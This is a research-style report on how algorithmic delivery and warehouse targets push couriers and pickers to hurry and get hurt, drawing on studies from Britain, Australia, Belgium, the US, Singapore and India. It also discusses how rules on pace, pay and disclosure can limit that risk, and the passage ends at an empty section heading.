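# Algorithmic work targets and physical risk to workers: the evidence on injuries and on the rules that limit pace

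## How a work target becomes a physical risk

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work, set its pace, measure it, and reward or penalise the worker. It began on ride-hailing and delivery apps, and *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026), an editorial in a Scandinavian occupational-health journal, describes its rapid spread into logistics, retail and healthcare. Much of its effect on the body comes through targets, which are the times, rates or counts workers have to meet. Some employers state these targets as rules, while others leave workers to infer them from ratings, pay and access to the next job. When a target is too tight for the conditions, a courier may run a red light to make up time, and a warehouse worker may lift faster and rest less.

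Food couriers and warehouse workers are the best-known cases. Truck drivers and slaughterhouse workers face similar pressure, some of it older than the software. Governments have limited driving hours and slaughter-line speeds for decades, so researchers can study a history that newer rules on apps mostly lack.

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about algorithmic management tools. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures use a broad definition that includes shift-scheduling programs, even those without AI. Across all six countries, only 14% reported tools that penalise poor performance. Among managers who use any of the tools, 27% reported inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health.

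### How software sets the target

On a delivery app, the target starts as a forecast. Couriers' handheld devices record where they are and when they accept and finish each job, and platforms train prediction models on those records, as *A Survey on Service Route and Time Prediction in Instant Delivery* (2023) explains. In *Inductive Graph Transformer for Delivery Time Estimation* (2022), an order consists of a retailer, an origin, a destination and a payment time, and the model uses past orders and the time each one took to estimate the time for a new one. This definition doesn't include how the courier rode, so a delivery made faster by running red lights enters the data as a short delivery time like any other.

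The app then offers the order to a courier and starts a countdown, which turns the forecast into an instruction. Customers rate the delivery. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) reported that on Chinese platforms a bad review reduced the rider's commission and a five-star review brought a bonus, with little chance of appeal.

An algorithmic work target can differ for every job and change overnight without notice. A conveyor belt runs at one visible speed for everybody beside it, and an inspector can time it, though workers can't argue with it. A foreman's order can be just as harsh as a software target, but the worker can argue with the foreman, who can also see the rain. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig work, lists the features that distinguish the software: continuous monitoring, constant assessment, automatic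 decisions, contact with a system instead of a person, and low transparency. Couriers see little of how platforms set their targets. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) describes platforms that hold vast data on couriers' behaviour but give them minimal instructions.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports a two-year study of Amazon warehouses, where handheld scanners log each worker's pace against a set rate and human managers use the scores as grounds for discipline or dismissal. It also cites the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who found factory workers speeding up their machines to beat quotas long before this software existed, partly for the pay and partly because winning made a dull job bearable. Employers therefore do not always force workers to hurry, and some workers may keep hurrying even if a rule removes the penalty for missing a target.

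### The time budget

A delivery deadline covers much more than riding. The courier waits for the kitchen, looks for somewhere to leave the bike, climbs the stairs and hands over the food. The speed needed on the road depends on what remains:

required speed = distance / (time allowed − waiting, parking and handover time)

or, in symbols, v = d / (T − w).

If a courier has 30 minutes for a 3 km trip and spends 18 of them on waiting, parking and handover, the courier must average 15 km/h in the remaining 12. If the kitchen then runs four minutes late, the required speed rises to 22.5 km/h. Losing two more minutes to a slow lift raises it to 30 km/h, the same 7.5 km/h increase that the four-minute kitchen delay caused. The required speed is d / (T − w), where d is the distance, T is the time allowed and w is the time spent not travelling. It rises at a rate of d / (T − w)² as w increases, so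 the pressure is worst on jobs that are already delayed.

The courier controls neither the kitchen nor the lift, so they have to make up any delay there during the ride. Because v is an average that includes stops, a courier can raise it by riding faster between junctions or by not stopping at them. They can also shorten d by riding on a pavement or the wrong way down a one-way street. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) recounts a magazine investigation in which riders for Chinese delivery platforms often received directions that went against traffic. Otherwise, the courier arrives late and takes the penalty, so the size of the penalty matters as much as the length of the countdown.

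In pilots that began in several Chinese cities in the summer of 2026, delivery apps measure how long a rider waits at red lights and add that time to the time allowed, so the wait does not raise the speed the rider needs (Sixth Tone, *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights*, 2026). Meituan, the largest Chinese food-delivery platform, said that it had previously estimated those waits from offline data. An average allowance of that kind is too short for a rider who meets every light on red.

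The same calculation applies to work at a single site. A warehouse picker with a target of 100 items an hour has 36 seconds for each. If a jam stops work for ten minutes, that falls to 30 seconds, and the picker has to walk, reach and lift faster to meet the target. The likely injury here is a strain or a musculoskeletal disorder, which is damage to muscles, tendons, nerves or joints that builds up over months, often from repeated or forceful movement.

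### The ratchet

Platforms update their models with data from recent jobs. If couriers hurry to beat a 30-minute deadline and finish in 27, the next estimate for a similar trip may be shorter. Caixin called this a "vicious cycle" in which riders race to meet a goal only to see it shortened.

A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose that couriers finish on average m minutes before the deadline, and that the software sets the next deadline at the average finishing time plus a buffer of b minutes. Then

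Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ − m + b

and the deadline shrinks as long as m is larger than b. With m at 3 and b at 1, it goes from 30 minutes to 28 and then 26. The slide cannot last, because couriers with less slack cannot finish as early. It stops when m has fallen to equal b.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) defines a prediction as "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts, and a model as stable if retraining it on the new outcomes leaves it unchanged. A stable delivery model may correctly forecast when nearly every order will arrive. This accuracy is not evidence of safety, because the forecasts describe couriers who are already riding as fast as they can or dare.

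A real platform's design affects how far it follows this path. Meituan says it calculates four delivery times for each order and uses the longest, Caixin reported. One comes from machine learning, and the others are based on conditions in the city, the usual length of each stage of the delivery, and distance. A minimum based on distance would stop the ratchet if the company assumed a safe speed when setting it, but one based on the usual length of each stage could shrink as riders' times fell. Falling delivery times don't prove that a ratchet is at work, because better dispatching and shorter trips would also reduce them.

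Workers could in principle protect themselves by slowing down. Economists call it the ratchet effect when people hold back because they expect good output to bring a higher target or lower pay. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, paid participants at a Texas university 20 cents for each charity mailing they assembled, over two ten-minute periods. Participants whose pay was not under threat averaged 34.6 mailings in the first period. Those who knew that making more than 29 would halve their own rate in the second period averaged 29.4. Others worked in groups of seven, and everyone's rate would fall if four or more members passed 29. They averaged 33.5, statistically no different from people under no threat, since each could leave the restraint to somebody else. Restraint partly returned when groups had three minutes to talk beforehand, and the average fell to 31.7.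 *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found that the effect also nearly disappeared once workers or firms had to compete.

Couriers on a delivery platform most resemble the group that could not talk. The platform's model pools the times of thousands of couriers, so one who slows down takes the late penalties but barely changes the average. Stuffing envelopes is very different from riding in traffic, and the experiment varied pay, not deadlines, but it suggests how a ratchet could continue even if every courier would prefer it to stop.

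### Who pays when someone is hurt

Under workers' compensation in the United States, employers insure their workers against injury regardless of fault, and in return the law protects employers from lawsuits over those injuries (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2017). Independent contractors are usually outside this arrangement. KQED, a California broadcaster, reported that drivers for DoorDash, Lyft and Uber are ineligible for traditional workers' compensation for this reason. Another station, KCRW, described an injured trucker named Shepherd, whose company said he was a contractor and so liable for both his medical treatment and the repairs.

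The gap in China has partly the same cause. Hao Zhengxin, a lawyer who advises gig workers, told Caixin that a platform basically takes no responsibility when a part-time rider has an accident. Platforms also hire riders through labour contractors, so when a rider crashes, there is a second company between the rider and the platform that set the deadline.

A platform has less incentive to loosen a deadline when others bear most of the cost of injuries. Suppose a looser deadline costs the platform c per order in lost business and prevents injuries that would cost h per order, and the platform bears a share s of injury costs. Loosening the deadline pays only if s × h is greater than c. If s is close to zero, the platform has no financial reason to loosen it even when h is much larger than c, though bad publicity or trouble recruiting may give it another reason.

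Research on insurance gives this argument some support. Under "experience rating", an employer's premium depends on its own record of claims. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) found moderate evidence that the practice is associated with fewer injuries. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculated that in California, claims fell 17% more at newly rated employers than at similar unrated ones in the first year. But fewer claims need not mean fewer injuries, because making a firm pay for injuries gives it a reason to dispute them as well as, probably, a reason to reduce them. Tompa told HR Reporter, in *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?*, that experience rating in Ontario seemed to affect what firms did after an injury more than it affected prevention.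 *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and, unlike earlier reviews, did not find that economic incentives worked.

### Five kinds of rule

Governments have intervened at different points between the target and the injury. Each kind of rule leaves some way for the risk to survive.

| Kind of rule | What it does | Example | How risk can remain |
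|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure limit | Caps how long a person may do risky work | A limit on driving hours | Drivers hurry within the hours they have |
| Pace limit | Caps how fast the work itself may go | A maximum line speed or a minimum delivery time | The employer cuts staff, and each worker handles more |
| Incentive rule | Changes what a worker gains by hurrying or loses by being late | A pay floor or a ban on lateness fines | The platform gives the best shifts to the fastest workers |
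| Disclosure rule | Makes a firm reveal its targets or how its algorithm works | A duty to tell warehouse workers their quota | A target can be public and still too tight |
| General safety duty | Makes a firm find and reduce the risks of its work, with no fixed number | A duty to assess the risks of automated management | Someone has to show that a particular target is unsafe |

Firms sometimes adopt exposure limits that no law requires. A participant in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* said that some Indian platforms log drivers off after a set number of hours. Laws often combine several kinds of rules. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work. According to EZA, a European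 workers' education network, the convention includes a duty to prevent accidents and requires automated systems to be transparent and open to human oversight. It will bind only the countries that ratify it.

The review by Dyreborg and colleagues found that changes to equipment and surroundings reduced accidents most, particularly where workers did not have to decide whether to use them. Training had little effect by itself. Legislation had smaller effects, but these could add up over a large workforce. By analogy, a minimum delivery time built into dispatch software should do more than a road-safety course for riders. The comparison is limited because the review's searches ended in July 2015 and it left out repetitive strain injuries, which matter greatly in warehouses and meat plants.

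### Why the harm is hard to measure

Injury counts are easy to find but hard to interpret. Caixin reported that Shanghai police recorded 325 road accidents involving parcel and food couriers in the first half of 2019, with five deaths and 324 injuries. Calculating the level of risk would also require the number of deliveries, hours or kilometres, and often only the platforms have those figures. Without them, a business that is growing looks as if it is becoming more dangerous. A rule that reduces orders also reduces crashes, even if no trip becomes safer.

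Injury counts are incomplete. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* notes that the main US injury survey goes to employers and so does not identify the self-employed. The Bureau has also confirmed that some injuries to employees go uncounted, but could not say how many. A second federal dataset, from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), cannot serve as an independent check because, as OSHA explains, both draw on records that employers keep. Many employers may not file at all. OSHA officials told GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, that they had identified nearly 220,000 possible cases of this in 2019. Some workers also conceal accidents. ZNetwork's *Food Delivery Workers’ Labor Conditions Are Abysmal* cites research by Katie Wells and Isabella Stratta in which several couriers hid car crashes from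 the platform for fear of losing work.

Researchers often ask workers directly, or measure risk instead of injury. *Do You Speed When You Dash?* (2026), a study from the US workplace-safety institute NIOSH, analysed 87 posts and 1,970 comments by food-delivery drivers on Reddit. Some drivers sped to protect their on-time rating or to please a customer who had tipped well. Others avoided speeding because the company monitored their speed or paid them for their time. The posts are good evidence of drivers' motives, but they can't show how many drivers were hurt, or how common speeding is, because people who post on a forum are not a representative sample. Speed is a factor in one-third of fatal crashes, so less speeding ought to help, but speed measurements alone can't show how many injuries were prevented.

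Before-and-after comparisons can overstate a policy's effect because governments tend to act after a bad year, and a more ordinary year tends to follow whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Zhang and colleagues found it among California employers whose safety rating had slipped from better than average to worse. Claims at these firms spiked two years before the new rating, then dropped sharply before the higher premium began. Measuring from the spike would have attributed that drop to the premium, so the researchers measured from the following year and compared these firms with others whose rating had not slipped in this way. Claims fell 6% in the first group and 1% in the second, so a first estimate of the premium's effect is a reduction of about five percentage points. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise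 have followed the same trend.

A convincing test of a limit on pace needs injury rates per hour or per delivery, counted the same way before and after the rule, and a similar group of workers whom the rule did not cover. For strains and nerve damage, it also needs several years of data, because injuries that appear in the first year may come from work done before the rule. The test must also record the pace itself, because if injuries stay flat after a new law, only pace data can show whether the limit was useless or employers ignored it.

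## Food couriers in Britain, Australia, Belgium and the United States: what makes them hurry

Couriers who get their work through an app report more speeding and more collisions than couriers employed by restaurants. The clearest comparison comes from Britain. Christie and Ward (2023), in *Delivering hot food on motorcycles*, surveyed 164 app riders and 155 restaurant employees, and interviewed 20 riders. Both groups delivered hot food by motorcycle. ETSC, a European road-safety body, gives the main results in its summary, *Road collisions more likely for takeaway riders in the gig economy* (2022).

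| What riders reported | App riders | Employed riders |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure makes them more likely to speed | 56% | 39% |
| Time pressure makes them more likely to ride through red lights | 21% | 12% |
| Their phone distracts them | 57% | 21% |
| A collision that damaged their vehicle | 25% | 7% |
| A collision that injured them or someone else | 11% | 6% |

The injury gap is the least certain of these. It is based on about 18 injured app riders and nine injured employees. With samples of this size, the five-point gap has a margin of error of about six points, so it could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap in vehicle damage.

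Christie and Ward also found that app riders had more penalty points on their licences and more often had an incentive to ride in dangerous conditions. According to ETSC, the researchers attribute the extra risk partly to pay per delivery and partly to companies paying less attention to riders' safety. But 39% of the employed riders also said time pressure made them more likely to speed. Some of the hurry probably comes from having to deliver food hot to hungry customers, whether riders are employed or work through an app.

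### How an app hurries a rider

Song and Fielbaum, of the University of Sydney, interviewed ten Uber Eats riders in the city and identified six features of the platform that lead to risky cycling. They describe these features in The Week's *Apps pressure delivery riders into courting danger*.

- **Stacked orders.** The app gives a rider several orders at once and may direct them to deliver the second one first. The first customer waits and sends messages, and the rider rushes.
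- **Restaurant delays.** Riders can't predict when food will be ready, and they try to recover the lost minutes on the road.
- **Competition.** Riders lose an order if they don't accept it at once, so they check their phones while cycling.
- **Bonuses.** Riders earn extra for completing a number of deliveries within a tight period.
- **Ratings.** Customers' reviews affect a rider's access to later jobs.
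- **Pre-orders.** Customers who schedule a delivery expect it at a precise time, but the kitchen is no more predictable than usual.

Ten interviews can show how these pressures work but not how common they are. They do help explain why phone distraction shows the largest gap in the British figures. Longer deadlines would do little to reduce that distraction, because a rider with plenty of time still has to look at the phone to win the next order.

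A platform can answer that it does not penalise riders for being late. Even where this is true, riders on per-delivery pay have a reason to hurry, because

hourly earnings = 60 × pay per order / (minutes riding + other minutes)

where the other minutes go on waiting, parking and handing over the food. Take a rider who earns £5 an order, travels 3 km for each one and spends 11 minutes on everything else. At an average of 20 km/h, the ride takes nine minutes and the rider earns £15 an hour. At 30 km/h it takes six minutes and the rider earns about £17.65, or 18% more, with no deadline or fine involved. A rider on an hourly wage would earn the same at either speed. The calculation assumes that another order is always ready, so the incentive is strongest at busy times and weaker when riders would only spend the saved minutes waiting.

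Song and Fielbaum propose changing the dispatch software to remove this incentive. The platform would estimate how long a rider should reasonably take to get back to an area with many restaurants, and would offer no new order until that time had passed, so riding faster would no longer bring in more orders. They expect that platforms and riders could resist this, since both would lose income unless delivery prices rose. They also suggest that platforms stop sending offers to riders who are on the road, and let riders choose settings in advance so that the app can accept orders for them.

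Some riders alter their e-bikes to go faster. In a study led by Pedro Mendonça, 62% of the delivery riders surveyed said they had modified their e-bikes beyond legal specifications, according to Heriot-Watt University's *Fair Gig Work Scotland research guides UK parliament on courier and road safety*.

### Food couriers and parcel drivers in Belgium

For *Occupational road safety in last-mile delivery*, De Roeck (2026) interviewed 10 parcel drivers and 12 experts and other interested parties in Belgium, and held a focus group with 16 platform food couriers. Both the drivers and the couriers felt pressure to deliver efficiently. The couriers' earnings depended directly on completed orders, which could encourage them to ride faster and work longer. Parcel drivers generally had more support from their companies and knew their delivery areas better.

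The dangerous situations that food couriers described mainly happened while they were moving through traffic. Those that parcel drivers described happened when they stopped near a customer or pulled out again, often on streets with little room to park or unload. A looser schedule might therefore help a food courier more directly than a parcel driver, who would often still have nowhere safe to stop. De Roeck found that unsafe practices in both groups were often practical responses to how companies organised the work and to the streets.

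### What drivers in the United States say about lateness and speed

*Do You Speed When You Dash?* analysed Reddit posts by US delivery drivers, who described apps that track the share of deliveries they complete on time. Some said they had received "contract violations" for extremely late deliveries, which put them at risk of deactivation (losing their account). Others feared losing a higher driver status and the scheduling options that came with it. One driver calculated that being on time for about 75% of trips would require driving well over the speed limit. These are drivers' own accounts, and they show that a platform can penalise lateness without fining drivers.

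The researchers collected posts from June 2023 to May 2024 that contained the word "speed", on forums for DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats drivers. They found 453 posts and comments that gave a reason for speeding or not speeding.

| Reason | Effect on speed | Posts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of drivers' traffic records | Slower | 145 |
| Company monitoring of speed | Slower | 98 |
| The consequences are not worth it | Slower | 89 |
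| On-time delivery metrics | Faster | 51 |
| Speeding is acceptable | Faster | 42 |
| Payment by time | Slower | 17 |
| Large tips shown in advance | Faster | 11 |

Reasons to slow down make up about three-quarters of the total, but they may not outweigh the pressure to hurry. A search for "speed" turns up many conversations about speeding tickets and misses drivers who write about rushing or running a red light without using that word.

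Record checks worried drivers, who said they could lose their account over a single ticket, even one they got on personal time. Company monitoring also made some drivers slow down, although many did not understand whether the app was tracking them or what would happen if they were caught. One driver, who slowed down whenever the app showed their speed in red, asked whether the company wanted deliveries on time or drivers within the limit. Monitoring has reduced risky driving in company fleets, often in combination with coaching from a manager, which the drivers on Reddit did not appear to get. Studies in Britain found that home-delivery drivers still felt pressure to speed with monitoring equipment on board.

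Drivers in a few places, including California and New York City, could choose to be paid by time. A handful who did so said that they now kept to the speed limit and stopped fully at stop signs, and one said they had come to enjoy red lights. This fits the earnings calculation above, but drivers who dislike rushing may be the most likely to choose this form of pay. It covered only time spent on an order, not the wait between orders.

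Newer drivers seemed to feel the most pressure. Experienced ones had learned to tell the app when food was not ready and to refuse orders from slow restaurants. The researchers suggest that apps extend the delivery time automatically when a restaurant or traffic causes a delay, which would give newcomers the same protection. They also recommend wider delivery windows, lighter consequences for occasional lateness, and showing tips only after delivery, as Grubhub already does.

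### Experiments with time pressure

Researchers can separate the effect of hurrying from the kind of person who takes the job more easily in an experiment than through surveys or interviews, because they can give the same rider less time for the same trip. *Predicting Time Pressure of Powered Two-Wheeler Riders for Proactive Safety Interventions* (Shevtekar, Maurya and Sil, 2026) reports an experiment with 51 experienced male riders in India on a motorcycle simulator. Each rode a 4.8 km urban route three times, once with ample time, once with 90% of that time and once with 80%. The researchers varied the order of the rides so that practice would not distort the results.

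Riders went 48% faster in the rides with the least time than in the relaxed rides. They also made risky turns at junctions 58% more often and braked hard 36% more often. Covering a fixed distance in 80% of the time requires an average speed only 25% higher, so the riders appear to have sped up more than they needed to, possibly because the researchers also gave them urgent prompts.

The riders imagined they were on their way to a university exam, not delivering food, and the prompts warned that the gate might close. Nobody can get hurt on a simulator, which may make people bolder. Shevtekar and colleagues cite research that found that behaviour changes in the same direction on simulators and real roads, though not necessarily by the same amount. They also cite an earlier experiment by Pawar and colleagues in which drivers at junctions without signals accepted smaller gaps in traffic when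 they were short of time. The likelihood of a crash rose by 127% under mild time pressure and by 181% under strong pressure. The larger rise under strong pressure is what one would expect if time pressure caused the crashes.

The experiments are harder to reconcile with the British findings on phones. Another study described by Shevtekar and colleagues found that time pressure can make riders less likely to choose to use a phone, because they concentrate on the task, but more likely to have lapses of attention. If so, the phone distraction that app riders report probably comes more from the app's constant offers than from the deadline.

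### Official injury counts

Injury statistics for couriers are poor in most places. Convery, Morse and colleagues (2020) found that the New South Wales safety regulator had received one report of an incident involving a food-delivery worker in 2017 and 19 in the first half of 2020. Song and Fielbaum report that serious injuries to food-delivery riders in the state rose from two in 2017 to 75 in 2020. These figures are counts, not rates, so the growth of food delivery may account for much of the rise.

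Singapore has much better injury data. Since January 2025, the law has required platforms to report their workers' injuries. The Ministry of Manpower's *Workplace Safety and Health Report* (2026) records four deaths and 40 major injuries among platform workers in the first half of 2026. That is an annual rate of 92.1 per 100,000 platform workers, compared with 24.1 in construction and 28.4 in manufacturing. Deliveries accounted for 37 of the cases and ride-hailing for seven. Vehicle incidents caused 38 of the 44.

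These rates are per worker, not per hour, so someone who delivers for a few hours a week counts the same as someone who rides full-time. An hour's work could therefore be more dangerous than the comparison with construction suggests. The tables don't give separate numbers of workers for delivery and ride-hailing, so the split of 37 to seven doesn't show how much riskier delivery is. The ministry notes in *Record-low workplace fatality and major injury rates in 2025* that workers on motorbikes and power-assisted bicycles were more prone to injury, but these vehicles would be dangerous even without a deadline.

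The trend is also hard to judge after only 18 months. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the rate of deaths and major injuries fell slightly, from 95.9 to 92.1, but the rate of minor injuries rose by about 18%. That rise may reflect more injuries or better reporting by platforms.

In October 2026 the Ministry of Manpower told Parliament that it had found no evidence that incentive schemes cause platform workers' accidents, according to Berita Harian's *MOM* (2026). The published tables could not have shown such a link, because they classify injuries by cause and type of work, not by how the worker was paid. A government working group on platform workers' safety is due to finish by the end of 2026, according to the ministry's *Workplace major injury rate reaches all-time low in 1H 2026* (2026).

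### Do the targets cause the crashes?

The British gap between app riders and employees may reflect who takes each kind of job. People who already ride fast may prefer app work, or restaurants may turn away applicants with points on their licence. The simulator results suggest that such differences between riders are not the only cause, since the same people rode more dangerously when they had less time, but they cannot show how much of the British gap these differences explain.

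App riders may also spend more hours on the road. If collisions rise in proportion to hours, app riders would have to ride about 80% more hours than employees to account for the injury gap, which is possible, and more than three times as many to account for the gap in vehicle damage, which is hard to believe. The pay system can also lead to longer hours, as De Roeck found in Belgium, so a study that adjusted for hours could remove part of the harm it was meant to measure. Adjusting for vehicle type could do the same. Everyone in the British survey rode a motorcycle, but elsewhere couriers may choose a faster vehicle, or modify a slow one, because they are paid per delivery.

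Self-reports also depend on memory. Riders who pay for their own repairs may remember a dented mudguard better than riders who use the restaurant's motorcycle, and people who resent an app may blame it for habits they already had. Survey results vary widely. *Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among gig-based food delivery workers*, a meta-analysis, put the share of couriers who had been in a road accident at 25%, but more than 95% of the variation between studies was beyond what chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular city. It also found lower back injuries in 43% of couriers, so counting only crashes misses much of the physical harm.

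Observing riders avoids relying on their memory. In the best-known observational study, researchers at QUT (2022), a university in Brisbane, watched 2,274 delivery riders on bicycles and e-bikes and 1,127 private cyclists. Of all the riders who faced a red light, 24% did not stop, and whether they were delivering food made little direct difference. This is good evidence against the idea that couriers are unusually reckless at junctions, though a courier who rides all evening will still run many more red lights than other cyclists who run them at the same rate. The study is weaker evidence about deadlines, because the researchers could not see how late a courier was running, and private cyclists may have been in a hurry too. Contractors on per-job pay were more likely than riders on hourly pay to have a phone visible, which agrees with the British survey.

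Changing a rider's employment status may not remove the pressure. In 2021, Spain introduced a legal presumption that delivery riders are employees when a company manages their work, including by algorithm. *Safety, identity, and inequity at the last mile* (Useche, Llamazares and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 bicycle couriers there in 2025, who still described pressure from the app as well as traffic hazards. But most worked through an account registered to someone else, and 60% had no regular immigration status. The law probably gave them little protection, so their experience is weak evidence about the effect of secure employment.

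Comparing cities before and after a platform arrives would avoid many of these problems. Duthie, Pocock and colleagues (2023), in *Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol*, describe a study of this general kind, which associated the arrival of food-delivery platforms in 18 Chinese cities with an average of 611 more road incidents and 51 more deaths per city each year. But a new platform puts many more riders on the road, and they would have some crashes even if none of them hurried. Ride-hailing has no food-delivery deadlines, yet Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *The Cost of Convenience*, associated its arrival in US cities with a rise of about 3% in traffic deaths, which is consistent with more congestion and more driving.

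No convincing study of this kind exists on the length of deadlines. Platforms could run one by giving riders a few extra minutes in randomly chosen districts and comparing crashes per kilometre there with those in other districts. They would also have to raise pay per order to make up for the slower pace, or riders would still have a reason to hurry.

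## Ten-minute grocery delivery in India

Until January 2026, Blinkit, Zepto and several other Indian apps advertised grocery delivery in ten minutes. With a deadline that short, a locked gate or a slow lift can use up much of a rider's time for the trip. That month, the labour minister persuaded the largest firms to drop the claim from their advertising. Riders say their deadlines and pay stayed the same, which suggests that the government changed little beyond the promise to customers.

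DW's *India's quick-commerce boom comes with human cost* (2026) put the country's quick-commerce industry at more than 10 million orders a day in April. By September, Amazon, Flipkart, Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy Instamart were all expanding beyond the biggest cities, according to Business Standard's *Quick commerce becomes the new battleground as festive season approaches* (2026).

### How quick commerce works

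Quick commerce saves time mainly by shortening the trip. Firms run "dark stores", small warehouses that serve only online orders, close to the neighbourhoods where demand is highest. A dark store typically stocks more than 2,000 products, according to *Forced Volatility* (Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Blinkit riders in Delhi. When an order arrives, a worker in the store picks and packs it, and software assigns it to a rider, usually on a motorbike or scooter. The rider takes the bag to the customer's door, then goes back to wait for another order. Riders earn nothing for the return trip, according to the British Safety Council's *India's 10-minute delivery model*.

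*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* reports that the software on Indian platforms also keeps a record of each rider, including customer ratings, complaints about delays, the share of orders accepted and how efficiently the rider travels. A late delivery can therefore count against a rider even if the app has no countdown.

Sekharan and colleagues collected pay data on 41 Blinkit orders from June to December 2025. The average order paid Rs 48 (about $0.53), covered 5 km and took 20 minutes, not counting the wait between orders. The researchers fitted this equation to the data:

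pay in rupees = 16.3 + 6.4 × kilometres − 0.01 × minutes

Riders earned about Rs 6.4 for each extra kilometre but nothing measurable for each extra minute. The per-minute estimate is rough because there were so few orders, but the top of its margin of error is Rs 0.63, compared with the Rs 2.9 that riders earned per minute on average. Riders told the researchers that they got nothing extra for waiting at the gates of housing complexes or climbing several floors. In *The Boring and the Tedious* (2025), 14 Indian delivery workers estimated that waiting took up 25–30% of their active time, and it was generally unpaid.

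Bonuses made up about a quarter of weekly earnings in the 23 weekly records that Sekharan and colleagues obtained. In *10-min tag goes, sprint remains* (Hussain and Khan, 2026), one rider said that the weekly bonus required 35 deliveries and at least two peak-hour slots. Under a scheme like this, the 35th delivery is worth its own pay plus the whole bonus, so a rider a few orders short near the end of the week has a strong reason to hurry. Blinkit also pays bonuses for working in the rain, when roads are more dangerous.

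### Blinkit's defence

Deepinder Goyal, the founder of Blinkit's parent company, Eternal, defended the service on X around New Year 2026. He wrote that workers pack an order within 2.5 minutes and that the rider then travels an average of under 2 km in about 8 minutes, or 15 km/h. He argued that the density of stores made ten-minute delivery possible and said that riders had no timer in their app showing the time promised to the customer, according to the Indian news channel NDTV.

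The argument is partly right. If a firm halves both the distance and the time allowed, the rider can travel at the same speed as before. But the 8 minutes also have to cover everything the rider does besides riding. The table applies the earlier time-budget formula to a 2 km trip, using illustrative rather than measured deductions.

| | Minutes left for riding | Average speed while moving |
|---|---|---|
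| All 8 minutes spent riding | 8 | 15 km/h |
| After 2 minutes for parking and stairs and 1.5 minutes at red lights | 4.5 | 27 km/h |
| After a further 2-minute delay | 2.5 | 48 km/h |

An average of 27 km/h is not reckless on a motorbike, but keeping up 48 km/h between junctions on a crowded city street is much more dangerous. For a 1.5 km trip, these speeds would fall to 20 and 36 km/h, so the result depends heavily on how far below 2 km the typical trip is.

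The example also shows that a denser network of stores, by shortening trips, makes each delay harder to make up, although the speed required on a smooth delivery stays the same. A two-minute delay raises the required speed by 80% when the rider has 4.5 minutes of riding time, but by only 11% when the rider has 20. The average speed across all deliveries is a poor measure of this effect because it combines smooth trips with delayed ones.

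Goyal also compared Blinkit with Zomato, Eternal's food-delivery app, where deliveries take longer and riders averaged about 21 km/h, according to Business Today (2026). He concluded that driving speed does not explain the difference between a 10-minute and a 30-minute delivery. But if both averages include stops, a shorter trip will have a lower average even when riders move equally fast, because parking and stairs take up more of the trip. For example, a rider who moves at 27 km/h and stops for 3.5 minutes averages 15 km/h over 2 km and about 20 km/h over 5 km. The figures therefore don't show whether Blinkit riders go faster or slower than Zomato riders.

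The orders that Sekharan and colleagues collected, at 5 km in 20 minutes, imply the same 15 km/h speed as Blinkit's figures, but the trip is more than twice as long as the one Goyal described. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but it might reflect how the researchers found the orders, which came from whichever riders at a few Delhi stores were willing to share them. The data don't establish the average distance for Blinkit as a whole, but they show that some riders regularly go well beyond 2 km.

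### What riders say about the deadline

In 2022 Reuters interviewed 13 Blinkit and Zepto riders in Mumbai, New Delhi and Gurugram for *Delivery race among Indian grocery startups brings road safety risks*, which The Daily Star carried. All 13 said they felt pressure to meet deadlines, which often led them to speed for fear of a rebuke from the store manager. One Blinkit rider reported having five to six minutes for a delivery. With the same 3.5 minutes of stops, the rider would have about two minutes to ride and would need to average 30 km/h on a 1 km trip or 60 km/h on a 2 km trip.

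Blinkit's chief executive had said the previous August that the company did not penalise riders for being late and that they could deliver at their own pace. But many of the riders told Reuters that they marked orders as delivered before arriving. If a customer complained, the rider faced a penalty of Rs 300, then about $4. A screenshot from one rider showed the app using the code "MDND", for "Marked Delivered, Not Delivered". The practice is better evidence of pressure than a general complaint, because riders would have little reason to risk the penalty if late deliveries had no consequences for them. But 13 riders are too few to show how common it was.

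Borzo, a delivery company with a commercial interest in slower delivery, ran a much larger survey of about 10,900 Indian delivery workers, but it is less informative than its size suggests. Outlook Business' *15-Minute vs 60-Minute Delivery* reports that 57.3% felt stressed during 15-minute deliveries and 42.7% during 60-minute ones. These figures add up to 100%, so Borzo may have asked riders which of the two was more stressful. In that case, more than two in five chose the slower deliveries, which would be surprising if the deadline were the main cause of their stress.

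The answer on safety was clearer, with 80.6% of riders saying 60-minute deliveries were safer. This figure reflects riders' opinions, not recorded injuries. Riders also associated 60-minute deliveries with higher earnings, which may have made them favour the slower service in general.

### Police and insurance records

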